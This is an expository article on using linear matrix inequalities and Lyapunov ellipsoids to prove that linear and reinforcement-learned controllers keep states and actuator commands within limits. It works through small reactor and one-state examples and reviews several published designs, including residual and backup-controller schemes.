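# Linear matrix inequalities for bounding the actions of learned controllers

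## Learned controllers, action limits and linear matrix inequalities

A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on unknown numbers, to be positive definite, which is the matrix counterpart of a number being greater than zero. Control engineers use LMIs to design a controller and prove facts about it in one calculation. For example, they can prove that the controller's commands will stay within fixed limits for as long as the machine runs, provided that the machine starts close enough to its target. This proof matters for controllers learned by trial and error, because the learning alone does not set such limits.

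### Controllers and how a program learns one

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into commands. The system it controls, called the plant, may be a cart, a robot or a chemical reactor. The state x is the plant's measured condition, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and the action u is the controller's command. The simplest controllers are linear and have the form u = Fx, where the matrix F, called the feedback gain, holds one fixed weight for each pair of command and measurement. A neural network also maps x to u, but it has many more weights and no simple formula for its largest output.

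Reinforcement learning produces such a rule from experience. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) describes a program that, at each time step, observes the state, picks an action, incurs a cost and finds the plant in a new state. The program adjusts its rule, the policy, to minimize the expected total cost. To find out which actions lead to low costs, it has to try some whose effects it does not yet know. Perkins and Barto point out that most algorithms guarantee nothing about the quality of control during this phase, and that exploratory actions can spoil the performance of a program that already does well. Freezing the policy ends the exploration, but it may be impossible to determine whether the frozen policy is safe in every situation.

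Industrial plants have physical limits that a controller must respect at all times. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control*, argue that these limits keep most learning methods out of such plants because the methods provide no safety certificate.

### Why a command needs a limit

Every actuator has a maximum output. When the controller commands more than this, the actuator saturates and the plant receives only the maximum. An electric motor may overheat before it saturates, since the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Large commands also push the plant away from the region where its linear model is accurate. Perkins and Barto use a pendulum whose angle θ from upright obeys θ″ = sin θ + u, where θ″ is the angular acceleration. The linear model replaces sin θ with θ, which overstates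 the effect of gravity by about 0.2 percent at 0.1 radian and 19 percent at 1 radian.

Saturation does the most harm in a plant that is unstable without control. Brufani (1997), in *Manual Control of Unstable Systems*, explains that when the hydraulic actuators of a high-performance aircraft saturate, the feedback loop is in effect broken, and the unstable motion may grow until it is unrecoverable. Stein (2003), in a lecture first given in 1989, listed as a basic fact of control that a feedback loop with an unstable component is only locally stable. One of his examples is the JAS 39 Gripen, a fighter aircraft that crashed on landing during an early test flight in 1989, which he blamed partly on its control system. Even for stable plants, Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, could guarantee that the loop behaves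 linearly, as designed, only while references and disturbances are small enough.

A small invented plant shows the mechanism. Let x₂ be the deviation of a reactor's core temperature from its target, in degrees. Left alone, the deviation grows by half at each step, and the cooling command u adds to it:

next x₂ = 1.5x₂ + u.

With no limit on the actuator, the rule u = −x₂ halves the deviation at each step. Suppose the actuator can deliver at most 1 degree per step in either direction. A deviation of 1.8 then shrinks to 1.7, 1.55 and 1.325, and the core returns to the target, but a deviation of 2.2 grows to 2.3, 2.45 and 2.675, and the core never returns. The threshold is a deviation of 2, where the growth of 1 degree per step equals the most the actuator can remove.

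Limiting the action and keeping the state safe are therefore different requirements. The command u = 0 satisfies every limit but lets the core run away. The rule u = −1.5x₂ brings any deviation to zero in one step, but at a deviation of 100 degrees it needs a command of 150. The two are also coupled. If the actuator's limit is halved to 0.5, the largest deviation any controller can hold falls from 2 degrees to 1.

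Choosing the gain involves the same trade-off. A gain of −1 halves the deviation at each step but stays within the original limit only for deviations up to 1 degree, while a gain of −0.5 stays within it up to 2 degrees but only stops the deviation from growing. The limits restrict the gain less as the state nears the target, and Wan and Kothare used this in *A Computationally Efficient Formulation of Robust Model Predictive Control*. They computed a nested series of safe regions in advance, each with its own gain, and their controller switched to the next gain as the state moved inward. In their simulated chemical reactor, ten regions gave nearly the same response as recomputing the gain at every step, and the controller found each gain about 900 times faster.

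The set of states that an actuator can be guaranteed to keep safe also depends on what the designer knows about the plant. Wabersich and Zeilinger give a one-dimensional example in which the state and the command must both stay between −2 and 2, and the plant contains an unknown force, which is actually −x³. A designer who knows only that the force never exceeds 8 in magnitude must allow for a force of 8 in either direction, which a command of at most 2 cannot counter, and so can find no safe region. Measurements at x = 2 and x = −2 show that the force there points inward, so the designer can conclude that the whole interval is safe, even with the command at zero.

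### Ellipsoids and Lyapunov functions

With several measurements, regions in a space of states replace intervals, and matrices describe these regions. A symmetric matrix P is positive definite if x′Px is greater than zero for every nonzero vector x, where x′ is x written as a row. It is positive semidefinite if x′Px is at least zero for every x. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is positive definite because x′Px = x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ + x₂)², which is positive unless both entries of x are zero. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) also has only positive entries, but it is not positive definite because x = (1, −1) gives x′Px = −2. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix is positive definite exactly when its top-left entry and its determinant are both positive.

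A positive definite matrix P defines an ellipsoid centred at the origin, the set of states with x′Px ≤ 1. If P has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the set is x₁²/4 + x₂² ≤ 1, an ellipse that reaches 2 units along the first axis and 1 along the second. The inverse Q = P⁻¹ has the squares of those lengths, 4 and 1, on its diagonal, so a larger Q means a larger region.

A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory of the plant. Perkins and Barto compare it to energy that a system keeps losing, as when friction slows a rolling ball and one can predict that the ball will stop without knowing where. A quadratic Lyapunov function has the form V(x) = x′Px, where P is positive definite.

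Add to the reactor the temperature deviation of its wall, x₁, which moves halfway towards that of the core at each step. Under the rule u = −x₂ the plant follows

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, next x₂ = 0.5x₂.

With V = x₁²/4 + x₂², the next value of V is (x₁ + x₂)²/16 + x₂²/4. Since (x₁ + x₂)² is at most 2x₁² + 2x₂², this is at most x₁²/8 + 3x₂²/8, which is no more than half of V. This proves, without any simulation, that V at least halves at every step from every starting state.

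A set is invariant if a state that starts in it never leaves it. The ellipse V ≤ 1 is invariant under this rule because V only falls. The state (0, 1) on its edge moves to (0.5, 0.5), where V is 0.3125. With the cooling off, the same state moves to (0.5, 1.5), which is outside the ellipse because V is 2.3125. In *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) call an ellipsoid holdable if some gain makes it invariant. The ellipse also limits the command, because inside it x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does u = −x₂. The actuator therefore never saturates, and the linear calculation applies to the real loop.

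### From a quadratic condition to a linear one

Finding a suitable P by inspection works for two temperatures and hardly beyond that. An LMI turns the search into a computation. Its general form is

M₀ + y₁M₁ + … + yₘMₘ ≻ 0,

where the M's are known symmetric matrices, the y's are the unknown numbers, and the sign ≻ 0 means "is positive definite". For the reactor, let P have unknown entries p and q on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The requirement that V must fall at each step then becomes the requirement that the matrix with rows (3p/4, −p/4) and (−p/4, 3q/4 − p/4) be positive definite. Its entries are linear in p and q. By the 2-by-2 test it holds exactly when p > 0 and q > 4p/9, a wedge in the plane of p and q. The values used above, 1/4 and 1, lie inside it.

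Many conditions in control are quadratic in the unknowns, and the Schur complement brings them into linear form. Let a symmetric matrix consist of blocks, with X and Y in the top row and Y′ and Z in the bottom row. The whole matrix is positive definite exactly when Z is positive definite and X − YZ⁻¹Y′ is too. The second expression is the Schur complement of Z. With single numbers a, b and c in place of the blocks, the reason is the completion of a square:

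av² + 2bvw + cw² = c(w + bv/c)² + (a − b²/c)v².

The left side is positive for every nonzero pair (v, w) exactly when c > 0 and a − b²/c > 0.

Suppose a designer wants a gain f whose square stays below a bound t. The condition f² < t is quadratic in f, but it holds exactly when the matrix with rows (t, f) and (f, 1) is positive definite, and the entries of this matrix are linear in t and f. For t = 4, a gain of 1 satisfies both conditions and a gain of 3 satisfies neither. The same step on larger matrices turns a limit on the commands u = Fx into an LMI.

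### Why convexity matters

The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution. A search therefore cannot get stuck in one region of solutions, cut off from a better one. If a candidate fails, some nonzero vector v makes v′Mv zero or negative, where M is the matrix at that candidate, and this vector rules out half of the space of candidates. The ellipsoid algorithm, which Boyd and colleagues present as the simplest method with a guarantee, repeats such cuts and shrinks the remaining region at a known rate. Interior-point methods are much faster in practice. Both methods also handle semidefinite programs, which add a linear objective, such as the size of an ellipsoid, to the LMI.

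If the LMI has no solution, a solver can prove it by finding a nonzero positive semidefinite matrix G for which the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of GMᵢ is zero for each i from 1 to m, and the trace of GM₀ is zero or negative. Any solution would make the trace of G times the combined matrix positive, but these conditions make it zero or negative. In the reactor with the cooling off, no solver is needed to see that there is no solution, because the bottom-right entry of the matrix becomes −(p/4 + 5q/4), which is negative for all positive p and q.

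A negative answer rules out only the kind of proof that the designer searched for. Boyd and colleagues note that a single linear plant is stable exactly when it has a quadratic Lyapunov function. But a plant that varies within a family of linear models may be stable even though no quadratic function proves it.

Convexity also depends on how the designer writes the problem. When the designer searches for the gain F and the Lyapunov matrix P together, the conditions contain products of unknowns, and even a condition as simple as fq ≤ 1 is not convex. The pairs (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) both satisfy it, but their midpoint gives a product of about 4.5. If the designer replaces the unknown f with r = fq, the condition becomes r ≤ 1, and the gain can be recovered afterwards as f = r/q. The matrix version of this substitution, with Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ, makes the joint design of F and P an LMI.

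### From Lyapunov to learning programs

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the first LMI in about 1890, as a test for the stability of linear differential equations, and showed that it could be solved by solving linear equations. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and other Soviet researchers applied his method to practical control problems, working by hand on plants with two or three state variables. Yakubovich, Popov and Kalman found graphical tests for larger plants in the early 1960s. Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii recognised in 1982 that a computer could search for a Lyapunov function by convex optimisation, and in 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that made the search fast. The 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues, the source of this chronology, reduced many control problems to a few standard LMI problems; it credits the substitution R = FQ to Bernussou,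 Peres and Geromel. *Robust constrained model predictive control using linear matrix inequalities* (Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari, 1996) moved the computation into the running controller, which solves an LMI problem at each step to find a gain that respects the input limits for every plant in a family of models. Perkins and Barto brought Lyapunov functions to reinforcement learning in 2002 by restricting the actions the program could choose.

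Their main theorem assumes that every permitted action either brings the plant into the goal region or lowers the Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ. The plant then reaches the goal within L/Δ steps, rounded up, even if the program chooses among these actions at random. The proof needs no assumption about the learning algorithm. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that the restriction may exclude actions that are safe and more efficient. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) belongs to a line of work that restricts actions in this way, using a Lyapunov function that the program learns alongside its policy.

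Perkins and Barto used knowledge of each problem, such as the mechanical energy of a pendulum, to find L. For a linear plant under a linear gain, an LMI solver finds a quadratic L without such knowledge, together with the gain and a bound on its commands. That bound does not apply to a neural network in the same loop, because no fixed matrix F describes the network's output. To extend the proof to the network, a designer has to limit its output, override it, project it onto a set of allowed actions, or certify the network itself.

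## Proof that a feedback gain keeps its commands inside an ellipsoid

Suppose that a plant follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the state one time step after x, and is controlled by the linear rule u = Fx. The designer knows the matrices A and B and has to find a gain F and a Lyapunov matrix P. The proof must show that a state starting in the ellipsoid x′Px ≤ 1 stays in it, and that every resulting command satisfies u′T⁻¹u ≤ 1, where the positive definite matrix T defines an ellipsoid of actions. If the two ellipsoids lie within the engineer's limits on states and actuators, the states and commands stay within those limits for as long as the plant runs.

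*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this proof to limit the model-based part of a command that also has a learned part. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses it for a backup controller that takes over from a learned policy.

### Making the state shrink

With u = Fx the plant becomes x⁺ = (A + BF)x. The Lyapunov function V(x) = x′Px shrinks at each step at least by the contraction factor α, a number between 0 and 1, if

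(A + BF)′P(A + BF) ≺ αP,

where ≺ means that the right side minus the left side is positive definite. A state that starts on the edge of the ellipsoid, where V = 1, then has V below αᵗ after t steps. With α = 0.81, V is below 0.13 after ten steps.

If the designer already has a gain, this condition is an LMI in P. If both F and P are unknown, it is not, because the left side contains the product F′B′PBF. A change of variables removes the product. Let Q = P⁻¹ and multiply both sides of the inequality by Q, once from the left and once from the right. This does not affect whether the inequality holds, because v′QMQv equals w′Mw with w = Qv, and every nonzero w comes from some nonzero v. The right side becomes αQPQ = αQ. On the left, (A + BF)Q equals AQ + BFQ, which is AQ + BR if R stands for FQ. The condition now reads

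(AQ + BR)′Q⁻¹(AQ + BR) ≺ αQ.

The inverse in the middle is the only term that is still not linear, and the Schur complement removes it. The inequality, together with Q ≻ 0, holds exactly when

[ αQ, (AQ + BR)′ ; AQ + BR, Q ] ≻ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. This is the shrinkage LMI. Its blocks are linear in Q and R, so a solver can search for both at once. Afterwards the designer recovers P = Q⁻¹ and F = RQ⁻¹. Every step of the derivation works in both directions, so the change of variables excludes no gain that the original condition would have allowed.

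### Bounding the commands

The bound on the commands needs one more LMI in the same unknowns:

[ Q, R′ ; R, T ] ≻ 0.

By the Schur complement of T, it implies Q − R′T⁻¹R ≻ 0. Replacing R with FQ and multiplying by P from both sides gives

P − F′T⁻¹F ≻ 0.

For any nonzero state x, this means x′Px > x′F′T⁻¹Fx = u′T⁻¹u, since u = Fx. So whenever x′Px ≤ 1, the command satisfies u′T⁻¹u < 1. The shrinkage LMI also keeps the next state in the ellipsoid, so the same argument applies at every later step.

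Cao and colleagues added this LMI to an earlier design that limited the states but not the commands. They set T = I/β for a chosen number β, which makes the action ellipsoid a ball of radius 1/√β. Mao and colleagues let the solver choose T, so the ellipsoid can be longer in the direction of a stronger actuator.

One may ask how much the action LMI overestimates the commands. For a plant with one command it does not overestimate them at all. In that case F is a single row and T a single number. Write x = Q^½z, where Q^½ is the symmetric square root of Q. Then x′Px = z′z, so the ellipsoid of states becomes the unit ball of vectors z, and the command becomes u = FQ^½z. The largest value of such a product over the unit ball is the length of the row FQ^½ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

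largest |u| over the ellipsoid = √(FQF′) = √(FP⁻¹F′).

The command reaches this value at the state x = QF′/√(FQF′). Taking the Schur complement of Q instead of T turns the action LMI into T > RQ⁻¹R′, and RQ⁻¹R′ equals FQF′. The LMI therefore holds exactly when T is greater than the square of the maximum command.

In the reactor with two temperatures, Q has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the gain F = (0, −1) gives a largest command of 1. Suppose the controller also reacts to the wall temperature, with F = (−0.25, −1). The command then has magnitude 0.5 at the tip of the ellipse on the wall's axis and 1 at the tip on the core's axis. The largest command is √(0.0625 × 4 + 1), or about 1.12. Checking only the tips would miss it because it occurs between them, where both deviations are about 0.89.

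### Fitting the ellipsoids inside the limits

Engineers usually specify limits on the state one at a time, each in the form |c′x| ≤ m, where the vector c selects a position, an angle or some combination of measurements. By the same argument as for the command, the largest value of |c′x| over the ellipsoid is √(c′Qc), so every state in the ellipsoid satisfies the limit exactly when c′Qc ≤ m². This condition is linear in Q, so it can be added directly to the other LMIs.

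The corresponding test for the action box |uᵢ| ≤ mᵢ is that each diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is at most mᵢ². Cao and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole, with a limit of 25 newtons on the model-based force. They chose β = 0.002, which bounds this force at 1/√0.002, or about 22.4 newtons, below the limit.

Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, do without T and write one LMI for each actuator:

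[ Q, rᵢ′ ; rᵢ, mᵢ² ] ⪰ 0,

where rᵢ is row i of R and ⪰ 0 means "is positive semidefinite". By the Schur complement this says that fᵢQfᵢ′ ≤ mᵢ², where fᵢ is row i of the gain, so each actuator has its exact maximum. Their example is the orientation of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It has six state variables and three torques, which gives three LMIs of size seven by seven. They treat time as continuous, which changes the form of the invariance condition but not of the action LMI, since a bound on Fx concerns a single instant.

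When the solver can choose T freely, the joint action LMI with the diagonal test is just as exact, because T can be arbitrarily close to FQF′. Mao and colleagues use a stricter test. They scale each row so that its limit is 1, collect the rows in a matrix D, and require I − DTD′ ≻ 0. Take two actuators, each with a limit of 1, and let T have rows (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9). Neither command can exceed √0.9, about 0.95, so the ellipse fits inside the square of allowed actions. But T fails their test because I − T has a determinant of −0.63. For this square, the test accepts only ellipses inside the unit circle. The two code listings in their appendix also swap the matrices of limits, so the state limits apply to T and the action limits to Q. Anyone who reuses the code has to swap them back.

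### A plant with one state

In the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the state grows by 20 percent per step without control. The gain F = −0.4 reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.8. V is then multiplied by 0.64 at each step, which meets the requirement α = 0.81 for any P.

The actuator limit restricts the size of the ellipsoid, which here is an interval. If the limit is |u| ≤ 0.2, the largest command, 0.4√Q, stays within it only when √Q ≤ 0.5. The largest allowed Q is therefore 0.25, which gives P = 4, and the certified states are |x| ≤ 0.5. From x = 0.5, the controller commands −0.2, −0.16 and −0.128, and the state moves to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256.

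The LMIs give the same result. Here R = FQ = −0.1 and T = 0.2² = 0.04. The shrinkage matrix has rows (0.2025, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.25), and its determinant is about 0.011, so it is positive definite. The action matrix has rows (0.25, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.04), and its determinant is exactly zero because the command at the edge of the interval equals the limit. The strict LMI therefore certifies every interval shorter than this one, and the non-strict version (⪰) certifies the interval itself.

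### Choosing the largest ellipsoid

The LMIs usually have many solutions. If Q and R satisfy them, so do Q/2 and R/2, which give the same gain but a smaller ellipsoid. To find a large ellipsoid, designers maximize log det Q, because the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of det Q. The logarithm makes the objective concave, so the problem remains convex, and Pordal and colleagues note that standard software accepts it directly.

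In the plant with one state, the requirement α = 0.81 allows every gain between −2.1 and −0.3. A solver that maximizes Q picks a gain close to −0.3, because the weakest gain allows the largest state before the actuator reaches its limit. This gain certifies states up to about 0.67 instead of 0.5, but the state shrinks more slowly, to 0.9 of its value at each step rather than 0.8.

The papers contain slips in the direction of this optimization:

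- Cao and colleagues correctly minimize log det Q⁻¹ but then equate it with log det P⁻¹, which has the opposite sign.
- Mao and colleagues correctly minimize log det P, while the accompanying proof speaks of minimizing the determinant of P⁻¹.
- Pordal and colleagues maximize −log det Q in their general problem and log det Q in the one for the quadrotor, and only the second is right.

In a problem without disturbances, the wrong sign would make the solver shrink the ellipsoid towards a single point, because any solution scaled down is still a solution. When Mao and colleagues compute a gain while the robot is running, they skip the optimization and accept any Q and R that satisfy the LMIs.

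Designers fix the contraction factor α before running the solver, or try several values, because if α were an unknown, the block αQ would be a product of two unknowns and the condition would no longer be an LMI. Pordal and colleagues have two such parameters and search a grid, which can miss the best value between its points. Dinh, Dogadin and Peregudin (2026), in *Globally Certified Invariant-Ellipsoid Control from Data*, avoid this problem in a related setting. They look for the gain that confines the outputs of a disturbed linear plant most tightly, so they want a small ellipsoid rather than a large one. At each value of their parameter, they compute a lower bound on the cost and the cost of an actual controller, and they use these to assess whole intervals of the parameter without trying every point. They prove that the search stops after finitely many evaluations, with a gain whose cost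 is within any chosen tolerance of the best possible. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and exact measurements, including measurements of the disturbances during data collection.

### When the model is wrong

No real plant follows a linear model exactly. Let h(x) be the model mismatch, the difference between the plant's next state and the model's prediction, so that x⁺ = (A + BF)x + h(x). If a stands for the prediction (A + BF)x, then

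V(x⁺) = a′Pa + 2a′Ph + h′Ph.

The cross term 2a′Ph is the difficulty, because it depends on the direction of the mismatch, which the designer does not know. For any positive number φ, the quantity (√φ a − h/√φ)′P(√φ a − h/√φ) is at least zero. Multiplying it out gives 2a′Ph ≤ φa′Pa + h′Ph/φ, and therefore

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 + φ)a′Pa + (1 + 1/φ)h′Ph.

Each term on the right now involves either the model or the mismatch, but not both. To cover the model's term, Mao and colleagues replace the bottom-right block Q of the shrinkage LMI with Q/(1 + φ), which guarantees that (1 + φ)a′Pa is less than αx′Px. For the other term they assume that h′Ph never exceeds a number κ in the region where the controller works. Together these give

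V(x⁺) < αV(x) + (1 + 1/φ)κ.

A state in the ellipsoid has V ≤ 1, so the next state is also in it if α + (1 + 1/φ)κ ≤ 1, meaning the contraction is strong enough to offset the mismatch. Over many steps, V settles at or below (1 + 1/φ)κ/(1 − α) instead of falling to zero. Mao and colleagues require this bound to be low enough for the state to return to the region where the learned policy may take over again.

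For the plant with one state and the gain −0.4, the modified shrinkage condition is (1 + φ) × 0.64 < 0.81, so φ must be below about 0.27. At φ = 0.25, the factor 1 + 1/φ is 5, and κ can be at most 0.19/5 = 0.038. Since P = 4, the tolerated mismatch is |h| ≤ 0.097. At φ = 0.05, it is only 0.048. The exact limit is 0.1, because the model predicts a state of 0.4 from the edge and the state must stay within 0.5. Splitting the cross term therefore reduces the tolerance by less than 3 percent at φ = 0.25, but by about half at φ = 0.05. Lowering α to just above 0.8 removes nearly all of the loss at φ = 0.25.

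The assumption about κ involves P, so a designer who fixes κ in advance has to confirm it after the solver has returned P. In the example, P = 4 and a mismatch of 0.097 corresponds to κ = 0.038. If the solver returned the interval |x| ≤ 0.25 instead, P would be 16 and the same physical mismatch would correspond to κ = 0.152, which is far too large for the condition to hold.

Mao and colleagues also check the mismatch while the plant runs. They estimate it by comparing the measured state with the prediction, and they add a compensating command when h′Ph exceeds κ. But the proof of the action bound covers only the command from the gain, so the sum of the two commands can leave the action ellipsoid unless something else limits it.

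A constant bound κ allows for the same mismatch everywhere, although for many plants the mismatch fades near the target. Cao and colleagues instead assume that h′Ph is at most κx′Px. The allowance for mismatch then moves into the LMI, where the top-left block becomes (α − (1 + 1/φ)κ)Q, apart from a factor that converts between two Lyapunov matrices in their design. Under this stronger assumption, V shrinks by the factor α at every step and converges to zero. In the plant with one state, a mismatch of at most 0.1|x| corresponds to κ = 0.01. With φ = 0.125, the model contributes 0.72 and the mismatch 0.09, for a total of 0.81. This equals the true worst case, (0.8 + 0.1)².

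For the quadrotor, Pordal and colleagues derive such a bound from geometry. They describe orientation by a quaternion, which is four numbers, and in their linear model the quaternion's vector part changes at half the angular velocity. Their bound on the model's error is sin(θ/4) times the angular velocity, where θ is the largest rotation allowed. The factor is 0.09 for θ = 20 degrees and 0.26 for 60 degrees, about half as large as the linear term. When the drone is not rotating, the error is zero. A constant bound would have to cover the fastest rotation in the safe set. They point out that the region such a bound can certify shrinks rapidly as the allowed angle grows.

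Wabersich and Zeilinger use measurements instead of geometry to bound the mismatch's effect on V. They fit a quadratic function of the state that lies above this effect, and they use a limit on how fast the effect can change to cover the states between measurements. The function may take negative values, so the design can take advantage of a mismatch that pushes the state inward. In their reactor-like example, where the unknown force is −x³, a constant bound gives no safe region. To keep the problem convex, they fix the ellipsoid's shape beforehand, and the solver chooses only its size and the gain.

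### Where the bound applies

The ellipsoid x′Px ≤ 1 contains x = 0, where the command Fx is zero, so the state limits and the action box must also contain zero. Cao and colleagues' test for fitting an ellipsoid into a box includes a case for boxes on one side of zero, such as a valve's allowed range of 1 to 3. No ellipsoid around zero fits into such a box, so that case cannot guarantee anything.

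The remedy is to move the origin to a state x* where the plant can rest under a steady command u*. The designer then works with the error e = x − x* and uses the rule u = u* + Fe. *Data-Driven Motion Planning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does this, with each ellipsoid centred on the desired steady state. The steady command uses part of the actuator's range. Holding the one-state plant at x* = 0.5 requires u* = −0.1, which leaves 0.1 before the nearer limit. With the gain −0.4, the certified error is then 0.25, half its value around zero.

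Mao and colleagues centre their ellipsoid on a scaled-down copy of the current state and use no steady command. The plant may not be able to stay at that centre, and the resulting drift, (A − I)x* in the linear model, counts as mismatch. In the one-state plant, a centre of 0.25 gives a drift of 0.05 per step, about half of the tolerated 0.097. The same choice of centre causes a more serious problem for Cao and colleagues. Their bound κx′Px, applied to the error, requires the mismatch to be zero at the centre, but their assumption only limits how fast the mismatch changes, which does not make it zero there.

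The bound on the commands also holds only while the state is in the ellipsoid. At x = 0.6 the one-state controller commands −0.24, which is more than the actuator can deliver, and the calculation with the factor 0.8 no longer describes the plant. The designer therefore has to make sure that the starting state x₀ is inside the ellipsoid. By the Schur complement, the exact condition x₀′Q⁻¹x₀ < 1 can be written as another LMI, [ 1, x₀′ ; x₀, Q ] ≻ 0. Mao and colleagues use a stricter condition, that Q exceed n times the diagonal matrix of the squared entries of x₀, where n is the number of state variables. With two state variables and Q equal to the identity matrix, the state (0.9, 0) is inside the ellipsoid but fails their condition, because 2 × 0.81 is more than 1.

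If the state starts inside the ellipsoid, only the shrinkage LMI ensures that it stays there, and that LMI is derived for the case where the whole command is Fx. Adding a learned term changes both the next state and the total command, and neither LMI includes that term.

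## Proofs for a learned policy that is added to the gain or backed up by it

A neural network can share a control loop with a gain F in two ways. In a residual policy, the plant always receives the sum of Fx and the network's command. In a switched design, the network controls the plant alone until the state nears the edge of the safe set, and then a verified linear controller takes over. The bound on the residual policy's total command holds only if the network has learned well enough. The switched design's bound does not depend on learning, but it covers only the backup controller's commands.

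### A network added to the gain

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the residual policy

u = Fx + v,

where v is the network's command. They compute F and P from the shrinkage LMI and from limits on the state, without limiting the command. The design that Cao and colleagues published in 2024 adds the action LMI, which bounds Fx for every state in the ellipsoid. The network needs no LMI. Its last layer applies the function tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies this output by a chosen number m. So v stays between −m and m whatever the network's weights are. For a plant with one command, the total satisfies

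|u| ≤ √(FQF′) + m

as long as the state is in the ellipsoid.

The designer has to compare this sum with the actuator's limit. In the simulated cart and pole, the LMI keeps the gain's force below 22.4 newtons. A network that may add up to 10 newtons raises the possible total to 32.4 newtons. The network's share of the range is 10/32.4, or about 0.31. Cao and colleagues use this ratio to describe a trade-off. When it is near 0, the policy is easy to analyse but performs little better than the gain, and when it is near 1, the policy may perform well but is hard to verify.

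Giving the network a share of the actuator's range also shrinks the certified region. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the gain −0.4 and an actuator limit of 0.2, the certified region is |x| ≤ 0.5 with the gain alone. If the network may use 0.05 of that limit, 0.15 remains for the gain, and the region shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.375. A program that adds exploration noise after the tanh, rather than before it, also has to clip the result, because the noise can then push v past m.

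### The condition on the state

The bound on Fx holds only inside the ellipsoid, so the proof must also show that the state stays there with the network in the loop. Let H = (A + BF)′P(A + BF). Then x′Hx is the value that V would take after one step under the gain alone if the linear model were exact, and the shrinkage LMI gives H ≺ αP. The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns the difference between this prediction and the actual next value:

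r = x′Hx − x⁺′Px⁺.

If r ≥ α − 1 at every step, a state that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it. The proof takes one line:

V(x⁺) = x′Hx − r ≤ αV(x) + 1 − α ≤ 1.

The first inequality uses H ≺ αP and the condition on r, and the second uses V(x) ≤ 1. Since x⁺ is again in the ellipsoid, the same argument applies at the next step. The published proof is longer. It considers how V rises towards the level r/(α − 1) and falls above it, and it relies on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that a single command will not move the state from that level out of the ellipsoid. The direct proof does not need this assumption.

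The condition allows V to exceed the model's prediction by at most 1 − α. It covers the network's command and the model mismatch h together, because

−r = 2x′(A + BF)′P(Bv + h) + (Bv + h)′P(Bv + h).

If the network's command cancels the mismatch exactly (Bv = −h), then r is zero. The network can therefore make a plant safe even when the gain alone would fail.

In the one-state plant with P = 4 and α = 0.81, the model predicts that V falls from 1 to 0.64 from the edge x = 0.5. The condition allows V to be at most 0.83 after the step, so the network may push the state outward by about 0.055. A push of 0.1 would still be safe, since it takes the state back to 0.5. A designer can remove nearly all of this difference by setting α just above 0.64, the factor by which the gain shrinks V. The condition is also strict near the target. At x = 0 with α = 0.81, it limits the step to 0.22, although the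 ellipsoid reaches to 0.5.

Cao and colleagues also give a stability condition, r > (α − 1)V(x), which makes V fall at every step. If the network keeps changing, however, V could fall by ever smaller amounts and level off above zero. Requiring r ≥ (α − ρ)V(x) for some fixed ρ below 1 prevents this, since it gives V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x).

### What training contributes

The quantity r is also the main term of the reward, so training pushes it up. The gain helps because it pulls the state inward before the network has learned anything, and Cao and colleagues attribute the fast training of their policies to this. But training maximizes an expected, discounted sum of rewards, while the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every step. Suppose that a run of 100 steps in the one-state plant starts at V = 0.9, with r = −0.5 at the first step and about 0 afterwards. The average of r is about −0.005, far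 above the threshold of −0.19, but the first step takes V to 1.076 and the state leaves the ellipsoid. The reward may also contain a second term, for example for saving energy, and training can then produce a policy that scores better on that term but has a lower r.

The condition also cannot be tested until the sensors have measured the next state x⁺, and by then anyone can check directly whether V(x⁺) ≤ 1. The theorem explains why r is a sensible reward, but it does not certify a trained network in advance. The 2023 design also fixes some of the network's weights so that its output satisfies known physical relations, which makes the output more plausible but does not prove the inequality.

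The bound on the total command depends on the same condition, because Fx can exceed its limit once the state leaves the ellipsoid, even though v is still between −m and m.

For a small m, a designer can avoid the condition by treating the network's command as a disturbance. With m = 0.05 and |x| ≤ 0.375, the gain brings a state at the edge to 0.3, and the worst possible network command moves it to 0.35. The state therefore stays in the interval and the total command stays within 0.2 for any network, trained or not. The 0.025 between 0.35 and the edge leaves room for some model mismatch. With this gain, the method works for m up to about 0.067, a third of the actuator's range, at which point the certified interval shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.333. A larger m requires either the condition on r or a second controller.

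### A backup controller

In 2024, Cao and colleagues used the gain as a backup for the learned policy. Their design is based on Simplex, a software architecture by Lui Sha in which a simple, verified controller can replace a complex, unverified one. When V reaches a threshold ε below 1, the backup controller takes over for a fixed number of steps. It runs in parallel with the learned policy, so its command is available when the switch happens.

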